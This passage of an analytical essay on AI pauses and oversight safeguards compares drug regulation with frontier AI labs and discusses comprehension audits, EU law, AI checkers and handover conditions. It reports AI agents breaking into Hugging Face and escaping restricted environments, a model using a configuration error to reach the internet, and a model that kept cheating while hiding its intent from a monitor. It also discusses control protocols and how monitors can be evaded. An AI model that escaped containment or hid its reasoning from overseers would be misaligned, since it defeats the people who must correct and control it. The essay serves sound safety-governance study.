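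Like the doctors who prescribed aspirin, the regulator asks for evidence that a drug works, not an explanation of how. A convincing explanation can be worse than none. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. A trial of 1,455 patients then found that 7.7% of those on the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo. Both drugs would have passed if the regulator had required only a convincing explanation.

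Much of the harm from this delay falls on patients whom the drugs could have helped. AIDS activists protested outside the regulator's headquarters in 1988, and it later introduced faster routes to approval. Companies recover some of their losses because American law can extend a patent by up to five years for time lost in trials and review.

The coronavirus pandemic put the system under much greater pressure. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before its large trial. The next month, the heads of nine Western companies promised not to seek approval for a vaccine until a large trial had shown that it was safe and effective. American regulators first authorised a Western vaccine in December, after a trial with about 43,000 participants. Russia's early start won it customers in dozens of countries, but neither the European regulator nor the World Health Organization ever approved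 Sputnik V. The Western companies could wait without losing their most valuable customers, who would not buy a vaccine without trial results.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

AI companies have no regulator that makes them all wait. For several years Anthropic promised to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped such commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not happened. He argued that Anthropic would have no credibility when it talked about risks if it stopped while others went ahead. The company said it would still keep the original commitments if it had a substantial lead.

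The competition argument for going ahead works for any company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader, RogerDearnaley, gave the example of a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet. But a second company might believe the same about itself, and then neither would stop, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

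Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy, gave a different reason for the change. He said the old promise had created pressure for internal risk assessments to understate what models could do, because a finding of danger could force the company to stop.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

Five months later, companies began to pause anyway. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training so that staff could test new safeguards. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would need about 20% as much computing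 power as the models being monitored, and this need continues after a pause ends.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown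 systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI was waiting until it could contain its models, and none of the repairs required knowing why the model had sought internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's account of the work, points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the company has to contain models it does not expect to behave well.

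Containment has an advantage as a reason to wait, because engineers can tell when they have fixed a particular weakness. It is harder to tell whether they have fixed them all, and some of OpenAI's evidence came from its own AI agents, which might miss what a later model finds. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Training now takes place offline. OpenAI says this will continue until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would be.

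### Calls for everyone to slow down

Employees had asked for a more general slowdown before these pauses. "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by staff of the leading AI companies, had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic described the statement as a call for greater coordination on pacing.

Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an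 extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This would mean waiting to understand how AI systems behave, not to understand each plan they propose.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Even so, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists new products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first eight days of October. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so this wasn't quite hypocrisy. But METR's November report found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

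Anthropic removed much of the detail from METR's report before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what was driving the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues noted. Secrecy has also limited the promised access for evaluators. Companies are letting them in but withholding some of what employees can see, partly to protect intellectual property, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

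### The delay since November

Amodei announced a longer wait on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft and to improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

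Smaller-scale research continues and makes up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

A second measure comes closer to waiting until people understand the model. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that this gives human researchers time to examine the new model. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait roughly 60 to 90 days after a large advance, and a regulator could extend that period. Both waits end on a set date, whether or not the researchers understand the model, unless someone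 extends them.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic is waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. The article still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company told investors in October that it had delayed a new model for more than a month, and false statements in that document would carry legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. The staff transfers count against that, since they would be a lot of effort just to disguise a gap.

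On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that AI beyond human understanding might be beyond human control, and wrote that the September pause had been a real competitive setback.

### Whether rivals gained

There is little evidence in rivals' releases that pausing made a company lose ground. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 during OpenAI's 11-day pause, but it must have trained them earlier, so the pause did not make them possible. OpenAI then released two new models in November. Anthropic's current delay will probably not affect its products until sometime in 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google continue to release models, and thezvi's *AI #196* describes the response to Google's Gemini Neon as remarkably positive.

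A delayed release provides better evidence. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. If he is right, the delay set Anthropic back, but the company survived it easily. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history. Its shares rose about 7% on the day the six-week delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

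These are short pauses by very rich companies, at a time when AI still needs a lot of human help to improve itself. A six-week pause would put a company much further behind in a race like the one in *AI 2027*, where a company makes a year's progress every week. The pauses show that a leading company can wait for weeks without ruin, but they are too short to show whether it could wait for six months.

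### What made waiting last

| | What people waited for | How long | Who made rivals wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Buyers to return | Seconds to minutes, or until the next day | The exchange |
| New drugs | Trial results | Usually years | The regulator, in its own market |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Repairs to containment | 11 days | Nobody |
| Anthropic's next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Nobody |
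| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Time to study a new model | 14 days | Nobody |

Everyone in the table waited for a test result, a repair or a date, none of which depends on anyone understanding the system. Nobody had to wait until they could explain what they were about to act on. A requirement to wait for an explanation would be harder to enforce, because people can disagree indefinitely about whether an explanation is good enough, and a company under pressure could settle for a weak one.

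Only the wait that the law imposes on every seller regularly lasts for years. Trials are slow anyway, so the law isn't the whole reason, but without it a company that skipped them could be years ahead. AI companies can't easily create such a rule among themselves, since an agreement to slow down could break competition law. Amodei accepted in September that some forms of coordination would need government support. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

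An American law would not bind Chinese companies, just as American drug rules did not stop Russia from approving its vaccine early. Russia lost sales in countries that insisted on trial results, but a state that wants AI for its own army doesn't need foreign customers. How long the United States could wait alone would depend on its lead. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by 90 days and China did not wait, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead.

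## Proposed safeguards: tests of understanding, AI checkers and conditions for handover

A law making every company wait 90 days would give people time to examine a new AI system, but somebody would still have to decide whether to act on the system's work. Some proposals try to stop people from approving work they don't understand, while others accept that people will approve it and try to give them good grounds for doing so.

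### An oral examination

Universities don't award a doctorate just because the thesis is good. The candidate also has to answer questions about it. Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to treat their researchers in much the same way, with what they call comprehension audits:

1. Independent auditors with deep access to the company follow its research and select a piece of work, such as a new training method or the conclusion of an experiment. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review.
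2. The auditors study the code, results and records before they tell the team. The team then gets too little notice to learn what it should already have known.
3. The team answers questions for up to about ninety minutes. Its members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Somebody on the team must be able to answer each important question, though it need not be the same person every time.
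4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They grade what the team understood when it approved the work.
5. After a failure, the company halts the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its permission to release anything.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, and be familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. This exemption makes the audits feasible, but a team could pass by explaining exactly how it trained a planner without knowing how the planner plans.

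If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find at least one failure with 99% probability, by the same formula used for sampling steps of the grid plan. If only one in 20 would fail, 17 audits would find a failure just 58% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. A company that passed all 17 could still have a failure rate of about 16%. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, the chance of finding a failure in the first case would fall from 99% to about 90%. Like any random sample, the audits are much better at finding a widespread loss of understanding than a single misunderstood change that causes a disaster.

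Nobody has piloted these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. Two auditors would grade each team separately to see whether they agreed. If the auditors found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood everything or the auditors asked the wrong questions. Examining a few teams on work that wasn't theirs would help settle this, since those teams should fail a good audit.

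The examination takes only about seven hours of staff time per audit, but the halt is expensive, so a company about to release a model would have a strong reason to press for a lenient grade. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could weaken the audits and say the best protection would be a legal requirement on all the competing companies.

The audits also have a drawback that no law could remove. If the grid operator adopted them, step 17,000 would fail, and the operator would have to ask for a different plan. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a system whose advantage comes from reasoning people cannot follow would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in ways they can. An audit can make people read a long plan that they are able to understand, but it can only make them give up a plan that is too difficult for them.

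### What an approver has to know

Auditors need a standard for deciding how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least a person in a given role must understand for their oversight to be meaningful. The person must be able to find contradictions and unsupported steps in an AI system's output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop. Excelling at one of these does not make up for being unable to do another.

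This is less than being able to do the whole job by hand. A doctor could still use AI to diagnose patients, but would have to be able to list the plausible diagnoses and notice evidence against them. Lin and colleagues suggest testing people without AI help, for instance by having programmers diagnose a deliberately inserted bug or doctors review charts with planted errors.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly. Under normal conditions, the AI system makes up for what people have forgotten, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. That is plausible, and it fits what Bainbridge wrote about control rooms, but the paper reports no trial and does not locate the threshold for any job. If nobody can meet the threshold, they say, the organisation should change the system, narrow the person's role or move responsibility to someone who can meet it. An engineer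 who could not judge the grid plan would then not take the blame for it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) focuses more on the moment of approval. It suggests that approvers record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that their thinking doesn't start from the recommendation. At important moments, the software could also prompt approvers to state what assumption the approval rests on, or what evidence would change their mind.

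A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues gives this some support. About 200 people made decisions about the ingredients of meals with an AI system's help. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though still some, when the design forced them to think, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. People liked the most effective designs least, so a company selling such a tool might lose customers to a rival whose software required less thought.

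Deciding first isn't always enough, since Holbrook's participants did so and still usually gave way when the robot disagreed. But the first answer at least leaves a record of the disagreement, which a supervisor can follow up. The grid engineers could not write a rival plan of 40,000 steps, but before seeing the AI's plan they could write down which substations had to stay in service and how much spare capacity a hard winter would require. If step 17,000 then disconnected one of those substations, somebody would have to explain why the engineers had been wrong to require it.

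Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. A reviewer who misses the planted errors may need a rest, more training or a different task. But people have to invent the errors, so a good score shows only that a reviewer can find the kinds of fault that people think of. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this closely is a form of workplace surveillance. Staff may also learn to improve their scores without reviewing any better.

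Poor reviewing can also affect later versions of the AI system. If a company trains the system on approvals from tired reviewers, it rewards plans that are confident and easy to skim. The next reviewers then see more such plans and have less reason to stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but have not measured it. It resembles what Wen and colleagues found when they trained models to win people's approval.

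### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used as safety components in running an electricity supply. Under Article 14, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand their capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret a system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

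Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that an AI agent is not necessarily a high-risk system. A planner that designed a new grid but did not help to run it might fall outside the category.

Even if Article 14 applied to the planner, it concerns understanding the system more than understanding each recommendation. An engineer could read the manual, know that the planner is weak on rare weather, take a course on automation bias and have a working stop button, yet approve the plan without knowing why step 17,000 is there. The operator might still have complied, because the Act requires it only to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lumbroso objects to this kind of oversight in general, because someone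 who understands nothing can satisfy a rule that requires people only to approve or reject. A court might interpret the duty more strictly, but there are no cases yet.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a good rule for faces, because each person can compare the two pictures. But if two engineers both failed to understand step 17,000 of an AI's plan, the second engineer's approval would add very little to the first's.

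According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), overseers need competence, the authority and willingness to intervene, and a correct picture of what is happening. The intervention must also be feasible and have tolerable downsides. A law can easily grant authority, but it is much harder to ensure that an engineer will be willing to use it when that would delay a national project by a month.

Since the Act applies to every company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, no company gains an advantage in that market by ignoring it. But companies will still compete to comply at the lowest cost, and having someone sign off on a system's decisions costs less than having them examine those decisions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that legitimacy and accountability both depend on overseers being able to evaluate an AI system for themselves, so both fail when overseers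 can't. People therefore can't count on one of these legal protections to make up for the loss of the other.

### Checkers with the same blind spot

If people are too slow or know too little to check a plan, other AI systems might do it for them. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), Karnofsky called this "checks and balances". Even if no AI system were safe on its own, people could have some systems criticise and supervise others. Christiano had doubts about this because all the systems might share the same flaws.

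A group of checkers misses far more bad plans when its members share flaws. Suppose that each of three checkers misses one bad plan in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same plan only once in 1,000. If half of each checker's misses instead come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss one bad plan in 20, and adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would hardly help.

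Existing AI models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. An operator that bought its checker from a rival firm would therefore get a less independent check than it might expect, and perhaps an even less independent one as models improved.

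A checker that shared the aims of the AI it checks would be worse than one that shared its blind spots, because it could recognise a fault and stay silent. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues designed methods for this case, assuming that a strong model was trying to hide flaws in code. A weaker model, which they trusted because it wasn't capable enough to scheme, flagged suspicious programs for people to inspect. Researchers can test such a method by instructing the strong model to cheat. But the method depends on how much the weaker model can notice, and the results of Engels and colleagues suggest that this declines as the gap in capability between the models grows.

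Another weakness of long chains of AI supervisors is that each system may learn what the one above it will approve, which only roughly matches what the task requires. Lumbroso argues that the resulting errors accumulate unnoticed because each layer passes on a verdict without any reasons that others could examine.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI checkers can narrow this gap by doing work that people have no time for, but more automated research can widen it by creating more work to check. Bodkin and colleagues report that the same paper proposes having an AI system attempt sabotage, to find out whether the checks a company really uses would catch it. A company can run this test before much is at stake, but it would not reveal a system that cheated less skilfully when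 asked to than it could for its own ends.

Of these safeguards, AI checkers are the easiest to use under competitive pressure, because they work as fast as the systems they check. They still need a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's monitoring does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that an organisation able to oversee its research may still decide not to spend the resources to do so.

### Looking inside the adviser

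A patient who can't judge a treatment can still find out whether the doctor takes money from the drug's manufacturer. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might allow a similar check on an AI adviser. The adviser's own account is not enough because, as *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warned, an advanced system could tailor a false explanation to the listener's limitations.

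The same paper points out that people could in principle convert any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which they could read but not understand. Researchers therefore have a better chance of answering narrower questions, such as whether a planner is concealing something.

Even one such answer would help the grid operator. After 300 successful village projects, there was still a 5.3% chance that its planner was only waiting for a more important job. Suppose a detector that examines the planner's internal activity would flag 90% of waiting planners and 5% of honest ones. If it didn't flag this planner, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. If it did, the chance would rise to about 50%.

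The operator would first have to know the detector's error rates, but nobody has superintelligent planners known to be dishonest on which to measure them. Researchers instead use models that they have trained to misbehave. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model did not. This is encouraging, though the successful teams used several methods, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone. Results from models trained to misbehave also may not generalize. The detector that Wen and colleagues tried succeeded with deliberately planted flaws, but that success did not carry over to their other models.

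Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu described a deeper version of the problem in 2021, with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People see only what the cameras record. They want to train the system to report whether the diamond is really there, but it could learn instead to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two kinds of report differ only when somebody has fooled the cameras. An honest answer matters most in that case, but people cannot check it.

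Competition threatens this safeguard because it encourages companies to respond quickly when a detector flags a model. Training the model until the detector no longer flags it is faster than stopping to investigate, but it may teach the model only to avoid detection. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw something like this in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about its intention. They were monitoring written reasoning rather than internal activity, but companies could be tempted to train against either kind of monitor.

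### When to hand over

In a handover, people let AI systems make or approve a class of decisions without understanding each one themselves. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, discusses a very large handover, in which AI agents replace human researchers. Clymer argues that the researchers need to build agents to which they can safely leave the problem of making a superintelligence safe, but don't need to solve that problem themselves.

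His conditions are that the agents are good enough at the work and that developers have grounds for trusting them. He considered two arguments for trust. One is that the agents are approximately aligned and will stay that way until they have finished. The other is that even if they are not aligned, they can't get around automated controls that keep working without people. On the second argument, he compared the agents to the subjects of a dictatorship, which may last for decades even though many of the people who keep it running would like to see it fall.

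Greenblatt has since argued, in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), that it is safest to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. People have a better chance of testing such a system, and it can then take over the work of making its successors safe. This is sensible, but a company that stopped at that level would have to go without stronger systems while its rivals built them.

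*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a more gradual handover. People would make decisions at set points, with approval requirements that depended on how risky and reversible an action was, and would relax those requirements as agents proved reliable. But this relies on a track record, and a system waiting for a chance to misbehave would have a good one too. Good results on reversible decisions are also weak evidence about irreversible ones.

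Taken together, these proposals suggest five conditions for a handover:

| Condition | Can people test it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| The AI systems do the work at least as well as the people they replace | Yes, on tasks that people can grade |
| They are trying to do what people want | Partly, through interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| They, and any successors they build, will go on doing so | Only over short periods |
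| Automated checks would stop them if they did not | Yes, against attacks that people or present AI systems can devise |
| People can take the work back | Yes, by practising |

The first condition is hard to test because the operator wants to use the planner for work that people can't grade, and its skill at village substations may not carry over to that work.

The third condition is the weakest. A handover might last for years, during which the systems would meet situations that nobody had tested and perhaps design their own replacements. A month of good behaviour before the handover is little evidence of how they would behave in those years. The fifth condition matters partly because people would not need to be so sure about the future if they could really take the work back.

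An operator could switch the planner off for a week and have its engineers practise running the programme without it. Lin and colleagues recommend such drills. Each one would lose the operator a week's progress, so a hurried company would be tempted to cancel it. The engineers' ability to run the programme would also decline after the handover, as they forgot what they knew and the grid filled up with equipment that only the planner understood. A test they passed in the first year might be poor evidence of what they could do in the tenth.

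A stop button is no substitute for these skills. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it. Wiener's operator could press a switch by hand, but he too needed to know when to press it.

### Improving people as well

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, propose that companies build AI systems specifically to do research with people, rather than have people prepare for their own replacement. Humans and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse failures together, and each would help the other get better at it. Companies would measure how well a system collaborates and train it to do so, much as they now do with coding.

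This approach would make understanding part of the work, whereas an audit tests it afterwards. Weston and Foerster also claim that it would be faster than leaving AI to improve itself, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things. If they are right, competition would push companies to keep their researchers involved, since a company would fall behind without them.

Weston and Foerster offer no experiments to support the claim, and it depends on people continuing to have something to add. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects and the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Yet they also want humans always to remain a necessary part of decision-making. They do not explain how people would still be necessary once AI had surpassed them at everything, rather than included only because somebody insisted on it.

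People can learn from stronger programs, as chess grandmasters and Go professionals have, but the programs improved more than the players did. A company could follow Weston and Foerster's advice for commercial reasons until its researchers became a hindrance, as human partners eventually did in chess. After that, it would need another reason to keep them.
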